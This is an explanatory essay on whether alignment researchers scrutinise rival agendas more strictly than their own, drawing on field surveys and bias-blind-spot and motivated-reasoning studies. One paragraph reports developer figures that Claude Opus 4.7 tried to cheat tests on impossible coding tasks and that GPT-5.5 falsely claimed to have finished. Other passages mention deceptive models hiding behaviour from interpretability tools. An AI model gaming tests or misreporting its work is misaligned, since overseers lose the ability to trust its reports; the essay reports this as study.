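# Why alignment researchers see flaws in rival agendas more readily than in their own

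## Alignment agendas and the claim about self-criticism

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. It is the technical core of AI safety, a wider effort that also includes company procedures and government standards. Researchers at AI companies, universities, non-profits and government institutes work on alignment, and they disagree about which part is hardest and which methods might work.

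These disagreements divide researchers into agendas. An agenda is a line of alignment research with its own methods and its own view of what the main difficulty is and how success would help. A holder works on an agenda and believes in it. An outside critic criticises an agenda without working on it, and often holds a rival one. One complaint about the field is that researchers criticise rival agendas with great skill but go easier on their own.

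### The agendas

Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews technical AI safety every year, lists dozens of agendas. A handful come up repeatedly when alignment researchers argue in public.

Researchers in agent foundations look for mathematical definitions of concepts such as agency, goals and optimisation. They think the main difficulty is conceptual, because nobody can yet say precisely what it would mean for a very capable system to be aligned, and so nobody can tell whether a training method has worked. Critics doubt that this theory will ever apply to the neural networks that companies build.

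Scalable oversight addresses a more practical worry, that people will lose the ability to judge an AI system's work while the system is still getting better at it. The baseline method is learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works only as long as people can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff do this kind of training in some sense. It lists about ten assumptions behind the hope that the method will be enough, including that deception will be hard for models without practice.

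Amplification and debate are two other forms of scalable oversight that try to extend human judgement. Amplification gives a person a team of AI assistants, each of which answers one piece of a hard question. Researchers then train a new model to match what the person and the assistants produce together, and repeat the process with the new model as the assistant. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the assumption that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Critics ask whether hard questions can be split into pieces that people can check, as amplification requires, and whether a sufficiently clever liar could win a debate.

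A model may contain knowledge that does not appear in its answers, and work on eliciting latent knowledge aims to extract it. This is difficult because a model that answers from its own knowledge and one that gives the answer a person would believe produce the same answers wherever people can check. Critics add that any extraction method may fail once the model uses concepts that people lack.

The natural abstractions agenda, led by John Wentworth, rests on the conjecture that different minds, human or artificial, settle on much the same concepts because the structure of the world favours them. Its proponents think the central difficulty is finding human concepts inside an AI system so that someone could aim the system at them. The conjecture is the obvious target for criticism, especially for a concept as complicated as human values.

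Interpretability researchers study the inside of the network. Some try to reverse-engineer its whole computation, and others build simpler tools that flag particular problems, such as a hidden goal. They believe that good behaviour alone cannot show why a model behaves well. Their critics question whether the tools will still work on much more capable systems, or on systems that try to evade them.

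A critic of an agenda usually attacks its view of the main difficulty, as Nate Soares did in a 2022 post arguing that most current plans miss what Soares considers the hard part of the problem. This makes it harder to say what counts as a flaw, because supporters of the agenda may see an omission the critic considers fatal as a problem for other researchers to solve.

### Why the disputes are hard to settle

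In most of engineering, people with rival designs can build both and compare how they perform. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why alignment researchers mostly can't. They want to know whether a powerful system will act against its developers' intentions once deployed, and nobody can safely deploy a dangerous system to find out. So they study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, weaker models and signals from inside the network. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply about the deployed system, and the paper classes that judgement among the tasks on which reasonable experts may disagree.

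Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905. Repeated testing eventually corrected an error that individual judgement had missed. Alignment researchers cannot count on the same correction, because a system they wrongly judged safe might already be in use before they discovered the mistake.

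Current models provide some direct evidence. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. Researchers don't need to argue about whether this happens. Much of the disagreement between supporters of rival agendas is about what more capable systems will do, and the evidence for that is indirect.

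What researchers are trying to prove makes this worse. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes alignment as demonstrating an absence. A researcher has to show that a system will not do something, even when someone pushes it to, and a deceptive system might pass the same test. Where experiments leave a question open, researchers argue about assumptions, and those arguments can last for years. The essay *Disagreements about alignment* warns that the field should not expect to resolve its internal disputes unless people deliberately try to identify each side's assumptions.

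Much of this arguing happens on two linked websites, LessWrong and the more selective AI Alignment Forum. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the discussion there as fast, detailed and mostly in good faith, but says that working on alignment professionally is not enough to join the Alignment Forum, where membership depends on the trust of existing members. Many of the researchers live in the Bay Area or London, and their friends, partners and former colleagues work at neighbouring organisations. A small circle of donors pays for much of the non-profit work. The largest, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, which the publication discloses. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish at machine-learning conferences. One reason was "All the people I want to talk to are already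 working with me."

That arrangement helps people understand one another's work quickly. It also means the person best placed to find a flaw in an agenda may be a friend of the researcher pursuing it, while a stranger who could also find the flaw may never read the post.

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who used to study the brain basis of cognitive bias, argues in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* that bias has more influence where direct evidence is scarce, and that it is scarce in alignment theory. Herd presents this as an inference. The experiments behind it mostly tested students and online participants, not alignment researchers.

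### Three claims and one quantity

The complaint that researchers go easy on their own agenda runs together three claims:

1. Holders rate their agenda higher than other researchers rate it.
2. Holders find fewer of its flaws than outside critics find.
3. When someone shows them a flaw, holders change course less than a researcher with no attachment to the agenda would.

Any of these can be true without the others. A researcher may think very highly of an agenda while knowing all its weaknesses, believing they can be fixed. Another may overlook an obvious flaw for years and then drop the work within a week of hearing about it.

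Researchers can find a flaw in their own agenda without abandoning it, as work on debate shows. Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate in 2018, also co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* with Bowkis and colleagues. The paper argues that existing oversight protocols, including debate, may not work for automated alignment research because they have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same possible errors. It still counts scalable oversight as one of the two leading candidates for making such research reliable. Whether carrying on was stubborn or sensible depends on how likely the flaw is to be fixed, which can't be judged by counting flaws.

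Only the claim about finding flaws allows a definite measure. The critique gap is the share of an agenda's real flaws that outside critics find minus the share that its holders find. If an agenda has *n* real flaws, and critics find *c* while holders find *h*, the gap is (*c* − *h*)/*n*. With ten real flaws, six found by critics and four by holders, the gap is 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

Only real flaws count toward the gap. If a critic raises thirty objections and six are sound, only those six count, so the volume of hostile comment on an agenda reveals little about the gap. For some agendas the gap may well be negative, meaning that holders see more flaws than critics do, since holders know details that no outsider has looked at. Critics would still be useful if the gap were zero, because the two groups might find entirely different flaws.

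Nobody knows *n*. If someone had a complete list of an agenda's flaws, the argument about it would be more or less settled. The sign of the gap depends only on *c* and *h*, though, so a study could in principle establish whether critics or holders find more flaws without knowing the total. The study would need judges whom both sides accept to rule on which flaws are real. It would also need to allow for effort, since fifty critics reading for an afternoon are hard to compare with three holders working for two years. Published criticism is a poor substitute for such a study, because a holder who finds a flaw early may fix it without mentioning it.

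### What surveys have measured

No known study has measured any of the three claims in alignment researchers. *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* reports that people in investing, medicine, human resources and law show the bias blind spot, the tendency to rate oneself as less subject to bias than others. Applying that finding to alignment researchers is an extrapolation. Several surveys have asked about alignment agendas or the risks behind them, and they provide partial evidence.

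*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the claim. Of the 515 researchers invited, most of whom had written key papers, 53 responded. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated the research areas within them from 1 to 5 for importance (whether solving the area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether about $10 million over two years would bring significant progress). Eliciting latent knowledge averaged 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability, from eight raters. Amplification averaged 4.00 and 3.22, from nine.

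A 3 on this scale meant "neutral", so people who claimed expertise in these areas thought them important but were lukewarm about what the money would achieve, which does not look like blind enthusiasm. But an expert on amplification does not necessarily hold that agenda, and because O'Brien and colleagues steered respondents towards areas they knew, there is no separate score from outsiders to compare with the experts' scores. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether respondents favoured their own research areas, because the answers were anonymous. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one direction as both important and tractable, which is equally consistent with holders overrating their work and with people choosing their work sensibly.

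*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on a larger sample. About 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through LessWrong, rated how promising they found various research directions and then predicted how the community would rate them. They rated interpretability and evaluations of what models can do highest, and theoretical work lowest. Their predictions were accurate, so researchers who favor an unpopular agenda almost certainly know that colleagues have doubts about it. Respondents also generally disagreed that current research was on track to solve alignment, but each could still believe that their own agenda was an exception.

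The claim about ratings needs a comparison between each agenda's holders and everyone else. Berg and colleagues did not include one among their seven key results, but they did publish the anonymised data. They work at AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment, and they expected those approaches to fall into the unpopular theoretical group. They warned readers not to conclude from the ratings that people should stop doing theory, and they took the field's pessimism about itself as support for neglected approaches. The warning is sound and they disclosed their interest, but an interpretability researcher writing up the same numbers might have emphasised something else.

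Survey answers are not difficult to split by group, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) did so for opinions about risk. It asked whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale where 5 meant strong agreement. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and engineers 3.57. A survey that asked the same kind of question about agendas, and also asked respondents which agenda they work on, would directly test the claim about ratings. Even a large difference would not show its cause, because people tend to join agendas they already think well of.

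*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum about a series of statements, after first asking a panel of 14 researchers. One statement was that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. According to *What is the alignment community thinking*, the write-up by CaML, the organisation behind the polls, 84% of forum voters agreed, while the panel was split, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. This difference does not show insiders defending interpretability against sceptical outsiders, because the panel was not a group of interpretability researchers. Most of its members focus on risks of extreme suffering, and one commenter counted about five who work primarily on animal welfare or digital sentience. CaML did not break the answers down by agenda, so the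 result does not supply the missing comparison.

The only evidence on whether researchers find flaws in their own agendas is a small pilot in which Navaie coded ten alignment papers. Nine contained a substantive discussion of limitations, by what Navaie calls a deliberately low bar. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers and one coder, the margins are wide, but the upper end of the 95% interval for the share of papers citing such independent checks is still only 27.8%. The pilot suggests that researchers do report flaws in their own work, but finding out whether they report the ones that matter would take the outside checks that these papers lacked.

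These surveys don't show whether researchers change their agendas after someone points out a flaw. Testing that would require following researchers from the day they were shown the flaw. For alignment, the closest available evidence is the public record of how particular researchers responded.

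## Why people think themselves less biased than others

Researchers who believe they judge their own agenda fairly have little reason to look for flaws in it or to ask someone else to look. Psychologists studying the bias blind spot have found that most people believe something like this about themselves. They tested students, travellers, online participants and members of other professions, but not alignment researchers.

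### The original experiments

In the first study in *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), 24 Stanford students read short descriptions of eight biases. One was the self-serving bias, in which people credit their successes to their own ability and blame their failures on circumstances. The descriptions used neutral words such as "tendency" instead of "bias". On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly), the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75.

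Stanford students might reasonably think they reason better than the average American, so Pronin and colleagues asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. The difference shrank, to 5.05 for themselves against 5.85 for their classmates, and was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. These students also rated themselves on procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long work will take. They thought themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these, though that difference could have been chance. People find out when they have missed a deadline, but a biased judgement usually feels like any other.

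Another experiment tested whether people would recognise a bias they had just shown. Ninety-one students rated themselves against other Stanford students on six traits, including dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70 to 80% of people do this, and said how they thought objective measures would rate them. Of the 79, 24% said the measures would be less flattering than their own ratings, 63% said their ratings were accurate, and 13% said they had been too modest.

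Some of these students were right to stand by their ratings. But if the 91 were typical of Stanford, and "average" meant the middle student, at most 45 of them could have been above average, so at least 34 of the 79 must have overrated themselves. Only 19 admitted doing so.

The final experiment most resembles a dispute between supporters of rival agendas, because it paired people who had opposite reasons to like or dislike a piece of evidence. Twenty pairs of students took what they believed was a test of social intelligence. Pronin and colleagues randomly gave one student in each pair a high score and the other a low one, then asked both how valid the test was. In 15 pairs, the high scorer rated the test as more valid than the low scorer did. All the students then read about the tendency to favour tests on which one does well, and rated how much their own and their partner's opinions of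 the test had been influenced by their scores. In those 15 pairs, students rated the influence on their partner at 4.30 out of 7 and the influence on themselves at 3.57.

Nearly all of that difference between self and partner came from the high scorers, whose partners had done badly and then dismissed the test. If alignment researchers react the same way, a researcher whose method has just done well on a benchmark could easily dismiss a rival's objections to the benchmark as excuses for a poor result. The experiment was small, though, and the difference was no longer significant when Pronin and colleagues asked how "self-protective" each opinion was.

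### Larger samples

FORRT's entry on *The Bias Blind Spot*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt of the 2002 work, published in 2021. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to pick a convenient analysis after seeing the data. They compared how 969 people rated themselves with how they rated others. Of these participants, 45 were students in Hong Kong and the rest were Americans recruited online.

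The participants again rated themselves as less biased than other people (*d* = −1.00, 95% interval −1.33 to −0.67). A *d* of −1 means the average difference was as large as one standard deviation, which psychologists would usually call a large effect. Right after 621 of the Americans had rated their own traits, the replicators described the better-than-average effect to them, and only 18% acknowledged any bias in their ratings.

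The Hong Kong students showed the blind spot even though they already knew about biases in judgement. Many alignment researchers have read about cognitive biases on LessWrong and may expect that knowledge to help them. The study doesn't support that expectation, though a sample of 45 students is only weak evidence against it.

Participants also claimed to have fewer visible shortcomings, such as procrastination, than other people (*d* = −0.34), a difference that Pronin and colleagues had not found in the original study. FORRT records the outcome as "mixed". The original survey of 30 students was most likely too small to detect a difference of that size. The effect was still larger for biases than for visible shortcomings, as Pronin and colleagues had predicted, but people evidently flatter themselves a little even about faults that are easy to notice.

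The blind spot is also common and fairly stable in individuals. In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) built a scale from 14 biases and gave it to 661 Americans online. About 85% rated themselves as less biased than the average American, and only one person clearly showed the opposite tendency. When 83 people from an earlier sample answered the same items again eight days later, their two scores correlated at 0.80.

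### Proposed causes

In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) attribute people's belief that they are less biased than others partly to vanity and partly to two habits of thought. They argue that these habits would produce this blind spot even in someone with no wish to look good.

One reason is the introspection illusion. Suppose a researcher who works on debate reads a criticism of debate, finds it weak, and wonders whether years of work on the agenda affected that verdict. Thinking back, the researcher remembers only reasons, such as a premise that looked false and an example that seemed irrelevant. The researcher doesn't remember thinking "I want debate to work", because biases mostly operate without leaving such a thought behind. The researcher therefore concludes that the verdict was fair.

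Suppose a rival dismisses a criticism of their own agenda. The researcher cannot search the rival's memory and has to judge by behaviour, and the rival appears to be defending work their career depends on. The rival may have searched their own memory just as honestly and found no sign of bias, but people give other people's introspection much less weight than their own.

The other habit is naive realism, the conviction that one sees things as they are. People with this conviction expect any reasonable person who has the same information to agree with them. They assume that an informed person who still disagrees must be influenced by something else, perhaps self-interest or loyalty to a group. Two researchers with rival agendas can each reason this way about the other, and they have many opportunities to do so because experiments rarely settle disputes in alignment.

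The explanation from vanity, which psychologists call self-enhancement, is simpler. Bias is a fault, so people deny it, much as they deny being selfish. Pronin, Lin and Ross tried to separate this explanation from introspection in 2002, with a survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport. Six psychology students rated 16 biases on how aware people become of them in themselves and how badly they reflect on people. The travellers tended to claim a bigger advantage over other travellers on biases that reflect worse on people (*r* = 0.70). They also tended to claim a bigger advantage on biases that people seldom notice in themselves, but that correlation was weaker (0.42) and not statistically significant. The biases that reflect badly on people were mostly also the ones they seldom notice, so the survey could not show which property mattered. Taken at face value, its results support vanity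 somewhat more than introspection.

Scopelliti and colleagues, however, found that the blind spot was distinct from self-esteem and from the tendency to exaggerate one's knowledge. People with a large blind spot were also more likely to call themselves better than average at easy tasks and worse than average at difficult ones. Vanity might explain the first tendency but hardly the second, whereas naive realism can explain both. For example, someone who is bad at juggling notices how hard it is and forgets that most other people are bad at it too.

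### Testing the causes

*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments with 1,057 Canadians and Americans. The blind spot appeared for every bias the researchers asked about, but the introspection illusion explained little of it.

In Mandel and colleagues' second experiment, 404 people reported, for each rating, how much they had tried to "get inside" their own head or the average respondent's, and how much they had considered the way people generally behave. In 2007 Pronin and Kugler had found that people relied more on introspection when judging themselves and more on general behaviour when judging others. Mandel and colleagues found that people relied more on general behaviour in both cases, though by a smaller margin when judging themselves. People who leaned more towards introspection when judging themselves had larger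 blind spots, but this accounted for only about 1% of the variation between people.

This result counts against the theory, but perhaps less than it seems to, because the participants had to report their own mental strategies and, according to the theory, people are bad at observing how their own minds work.

Mandel and colleagues favoured the explanation that the experiments themselves create much of the effect. Participants read that psychologists have found a certain tendency in people, and then rate how strongly the average respondent shows it. The natural answer is to repeat the finding, but accepting it doesn't commit participants to any particular answer about themselves. If so, answers about other people should cluster on the high side, and answers about oneself should vary more. Both predictions held. In the first experiment, 74% of participants placed the average respondent above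 the midpoint of the scale, and 50% placed themselves there.

These results are weaker support than they appear. If people rate others as more biased than themselves, for whatever reason, more of them will put others above the midpoint than put themselves there. Self-ratings would also vary more than ratings of others under almost any theory, because people differ from one another but all rate the same average respondent.

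The 2002 study offers better support for the idea that people see extra bias mainly in an abstract average person. Students in its first survey also rated one of their parents, and considered the parent about as biased as themselves. If the idea is right, the blind spot should be weaker between researchers who know each other well, as many in alignment do. But people may just be generous to their parents, and in the experiment with the fake test, students saw more bias in one particular stranger than in themselves. The question is still open, and the answer affects how much of the laboratory effect to expect in a real dispute.

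### Whether cognitive ability helps

Alignment researchers are highly educated, but intelligence does not seem to protect people from the blind spot. In a 2012 study by West, Meserve and Stanovich, people who did better on several measures of thinking ability, including self-reported scores on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, tended to have larger blind spots.

People may misremember or inflate their exam scores, so Mandel and colleagues gave their participants an ability test. They found the same tendency in both experiments, with a small correlation of 0.20 between ability and the blind spot, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The direction of the relationship isn't settled. Scopelliti and colleagues found that the blind spot had a correlation of −0.13 with self-reported SAT maths scores and −0.23 with a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers, which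 suggests that ability protects slightly against it. No study has found that ability comes close to removing the blind spot.

*The New Yorker* reported West and colleagues' 2012 result as evidence that clever people are more prone to cognitive biases. A comment on the LessWrong post *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* pointed out that West and colleagues had not claimed this, and that abler people are less prone to most biases. Mandel and colleagues found that abler participants were less prone to three of the six biases they tested, including anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards an arbitrary number. But this resistance did not explain the abler participants' larger blind spots. Reasoning well and knowing how one's reasoning compares with other people's seem to be largely separate skills.

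### Researchers judging their own work

Scientists also seem to overrate their own fields, even though criticising evidence is part of their job. Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög asked 11,050 researchers in Sweden how well they follow good research practice compared with their peers, and 44% rated themselves better. That figure alone proves little, because nearly half of any group can be better than its middle member. But the researchers also tended to rate their own field above others, which can't be right for every field. The survey was about research ethics and conduct, and a scrupulous researcher may still overlook a flaw in a theory.

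Forensic examiners, who compare fingerprints and other evidence for courts, are a closer match to alignment researchers in one respect, because they make expert judgements that others find hard to check. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2017 global survey by Kukucka and colleagues as showing that examiners regard bias as a problem in other examiners but see much less of it in their own judgements. Their expertise apparently does not make them as alert to their own bias as to that of others. The same is plausibly true of alignment researchers, but this is a guess.

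People who write machine-learning papers are the group closest to alignment researchers, and some alignment researchers are among them. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022) describes a survey of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, one of the field's main conferences. Before the decisions, they estimated the probability that the conference would accept each of their papers. The median estimate was about 70%, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), but the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions.

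Authors' forecasts of whether NeurIPS would accept their papers are better evidence than people's ratings of their own character, because the forecasts can be checked against the outcomes. Unless the authors who responded had unusually good papers, their forecasts were nearly three times too high. Overrating their own work would explain this, but so would ignoring the acceptance rate or expecting reviewers to agree with each other more than they do. NeurIPS reviewers disagree a good deal, and co-authors also disagreed when they ranked the papers they had written together. The forecasts are consistent with researchers overrating their own work, but a rejection doesn't show that a paper had flaws its authors missed.

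### From beliefs about bias to missed flaws

These studies measured what people believe about their own bias or their own work. They didn't count flaws, so they didn't measure the critique gap. A researcher who wrongly believes they are unbiased could still find every flaw in an agenda by checking it carefully, and one who admits to bias could miss all of them.

Some people who think themselves less biased than others are right. Scopelliti and colleagues reasoned that if the blind spot were mostly accurate self-knowledge, people with high blind-spot scores should make better decisions. Among the 100 people who took a long test of decision-making, they found no meaningful relation in either direction. Mandel and colleagues compared people's claims about six specific biases with their behaviour. For five of the biases, the claims did not indicate who was biased. The partial exception was the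 halo effect, in which one good quality colours the judgement of the rest. People who thought themselves less prone to it than others did show less of it. A researcher's confidence in their own objectivity is therefore no evidence that they are biased, let alone that their agenda is mistaken.

Outside critics presumably have the blind spot too. A critic who works on interpretability will feel as objective about debate as a debate researcher does, and may be just as wrong. The blind spot alone would explain why each side accuses the other of bias, but not why critics find more flaws in an agenda than its own researchers do. That would require the researchers to examine their agenda less strictly than critics do. Experiments on how people judge arguments for and against their own views test this more directly.

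The blind spot may affect how people respond to criticism more than how well they find flaws. Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with larger blind spots gave less weight to other people's advice when revising their own judgements, and benefited less from training against a different bias. If an agenda's holders behave the same way, those surest of their own fairness would be the slowest to change course when a critic is right. That would support the claim that holders fail to respond to criticism, even if they were as good as critics at finding flaws.

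## Why people check opposing arguments more strictly

People tend to stop looking for mistakes in an argument sooner when they like its conclusion. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that people ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they want to be true and "Must I believe this?" about claims they want to be false. They can find some support for almost any claim and some fault with almost any evidence, so a claim passes the first test more easily than the second.

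Selective scrutiny means checking arguments for unwelcome conclusions more strictly than arguments for conclusions one already accepts. It is often motivated reasoning, in which wanting to reach a conclusion affects which evidence a person seeks and how strictly they judge it. But people who don't want a particular conclusion may also check a claim more strictly because it contradicts what they think they know. Most experiments on this tested students or people recruited online. A few tested scientists, and none tested alignment researchers.

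### Where the search for errors stops

Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. Their desire for that conclusion, which may come from money, status or years of work, influences which memories and rules of evidence come to mind. People don't notice what failed to come to mind, so an alignment researcher could defend an agenda with an honest list of reasons without realizing that, with the same knowledge, they would have listed different reasons if they had wanted the opposite conclusion.

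Kunda described an experiment with B. R. Sherman in which people read about a study of caffeine and a serious disease. Some read that caffeine made the disease progress, which was bad news for heavy consumers, and others read that it held the disease back, which was bad news for light consumers. Those who got bad news listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods as less sound. They could still tell the stronger parts of the study from the weaker ones, but they gave the strong parts less credit than other readers did. A researcher might likewise read a critique of their own agenda attentively, pick out its best points and still underrate them.

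In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied when people stop looking for evidence. In one study, participants turned over cards to learn about a student. According to Decision Science News, a blog on research into judgement, participants who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while others kept looking for a reason to say something nice about him. In another study, students took a test for an enzyme that Ditto and Lopez had made up. In *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (1998), MacCoun reports that students with an alarming result were more than twice as likely to repeat the test. Repeating it seems sensible, but these students also thought the disease less serious and more common than students with a reassuring result did, which MacCoun takes as a sign that they were protecting themselves from bad news.

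An unwelcome conclusion can also make people reason better. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan showed this in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), using a type of puzzle that only about 20% of people usually solve. They first used a questionnaire to class 44 Cornell students as high or low in emotional volatility. Some students then had to test the claim that all the highly volatile men in a group of monks and rabbis had died early, and others the claim that all the men low in volatility had. Each of four cards stood for one of the men, with his volatility on one side and whether he died early or late on the other. Students could see only one side of each card and had to choose two cards to turn over.

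Testing the claim that highly volatile men died early requires turning over two cards. One shows a highly volatile man, who may have died late. The other shows a man who died late, who may have been highly volatile. Most people overlook the second card, and many instead choose the card of the man who died early, although nothing on its back could disprove the claim.

Among students whose own type supposedly died early, 46% (11 of 24) chose the right pair, against 10% (2 of 20) of the others. These groups are small, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. But Dawson and colleagues assigned the claims at random, so the threatened students probably weren't cleverer to begin with. They had a reason to look for a case that would disprove the claim. If alignment researchers behave similarly, an outside critic of debate could find a flaw that its supporters miss, even if the critic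 is no more able or better informed.

Better reasoning ability doesn't seem to reduce this bias. A 2013 review by Stanovich, West and Toplak describes work by Klaczynski and colleagues in which people criticised flawed experiments. Those with higher verbal ability reasoned better overall, but verbal ability did not predict how much harsher people were on results they disagreed with. The LessWrong essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* warns that knowing a lot about biases gives people more ways to dismiss arguments they dislike.

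### One's own argument in a stranger's name

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) had people judge an argument twice, once as its author and once as a reader. They recruited 237 Americans online and gave them five short logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose one of five answers and wrote their reason. They then saw each puzzle again, along with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer with an argument for it, supposedly from another participant. They could keep their answer or change it.

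On the fourth puzzle, the researchers showed participants their own answer and argument from a few minutes earlier, but attributed them to another participant. They also told participants that they had given a different answer, which was the right one if they had been wrong and the most common wrong one if they had been right. At the end, the researchers described the switch and asked whether participants had noticed it. The main results cover only the people who said they hadn't.

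A second experiment, with 174 people, added a step at the beginning in which participants gave a quick, intuitive answer to each puzzle. They then wrote an argument for that answer and could change their minds before the researchers played the same trick.

| Trouche and colleagues | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had noticed the trick | 53% | 46% |
| *Among those who had not noticed:* | | |
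| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer was right | 41% | 43% |
| Right answers before the trick | 41% | 43% |
| Right answers after the trick | 62% | 64% |

The added step shows that people gain little from checking an argument while they write it. On the puzzle that the researchers later manipulated, participants changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Practice is also unlikely to explain the later improvement, because participants had already worked through the puzzles a second time without getting better at them.

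The rise in right answers is less impressive than it looks, though, because participants who had been wrong became right just by sticking to the answer on the screen. If participants in the first experiment had rejected good and bad arguments equally often, the share of right answers would still have risen from 41% to about 51%. They rejected more of their bad arguments than of their good ones, which is better evidence that they were reading critically.

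Participants also rejected many good arguments. In the first experiment, 59% of all the arguments supported wrong answers, compared with 70% of the ones participants rejected, so a rejection was only slight evidence that an argument was bad. If critics of alignment agendas judge arguments the same way, they will find real flaws that supporters missed but also raise many mistaken objections.

Excluding the participants who noticed the trick limits what the experiments show. The science blogger Neuroskeptic (2015) pointed out that these participants tended to have done well on the puzzles. In the first experiment, 64% of participants with the right answer said they had noticed, compared with 41% of those with a wrong one. The people left in the analysis may not have been paying much attention to the puzzles or to their own answers. Someone who understood their own argument well would probably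 recognise it, and might also have accepted it from a stranger. The 56% is therefore not an estimate for people in general.

Trouche and colleagues made the exclusions to ensure that everyone left believed the argument was a stranger's. They probably excluded too many people, because only 32% of those who claimed to have noticed could say which puzzle was involved. Even if everyone excluded is counted as accepting their own argument, about a quarter of all participants rejected theirs. The experiment would be hard to run on alignment researchers, who would presumably recognise an argument they had been making for years.

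The trick also changed two things at once, making the argument seem to come from a stranger and its conclusion seem like one the participant disagreed with. Either change could have made people stricter. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a later experiment in which Trouche, Shao and Mercier gave people equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect how people judged the arguments. This suggests that disagreement matters more than the name attached to an argument, although comparing trusted and distrusted sources is not quite the same as comparing oneself with a stranger. If disagreement is what matters, researchers will go easy on anyone's argument for their own agenda, and hiding authors' names won't change that.

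No outside team seems to have published a replication. The best support for the figures is that they were nearly the same in both experiments.

### Reasoning for an audience

Mercier and Sperber proposed an explanation for this pattern in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). Their argumentative theory is that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them. Speakers can't foresee every objection, so they save effort by starting with a rough argument and repairing it where the listener objects. Listeners benefit from being careful because accepting bad arguments will mislead them. If they are right, people should reason badly when alone and much better with others who disagree. Trouche and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people accepted the right answer to a logic puzzle once they heard a good argument for it.

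If the theory is right, researchers who miss flaws in their own agenda are reasoning normally, and the remedy is to argue with critics. Some research on accountability fits this. Kunda reviews experiments, several of them by Philip Tetlock, in which people who expected to justify their judgements to others showed less of several common biases, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence. By analogy, a researcher would benefit more from expecting a critic while doing the work than from meeting one after publishing it.

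A weakness of the theory is that people also reason alone, to make plans or solve practical problems, when there is nobody to persuade. Trouche and colleagues offer the theory as one interpretation of their results, but their experiments don't test it against simpler explanations. People who merely wanted to save effort, for example, would also check their own arguments loosely.

Arguing with other people doesn't reliably improve judgement. MacCoun cites a 1996 study by Kuhn and Lao in which people who discussed a topic or wrote essays about it moved to more extreme views as often as people who read mixed evidence. Logic puzzles are a favourable case for the theory because they have answers that one person can prove to another, which many disputes about alignment don't have. Mercier and Sperber also expect people to put less effort into understanding reasons from someone they don't respect,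 so alignment researchers may not closely read a sound argument from a critic who has no standing among them.

### Scientists judging welcome and unwelcome results

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) tested whether scientists judge a study's methods by its results. Mahoney asked 75 guest reviewers of a behaviourist psychology journal to assess a made-up manuscript, and 67 replied. The manuscript was about whether rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest in it, which behaviourists strongly denied. The methods were the same in every version, but the results differed. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the methods 4.2 on average when the results favoured behaviourism and 2.4 when they did not.

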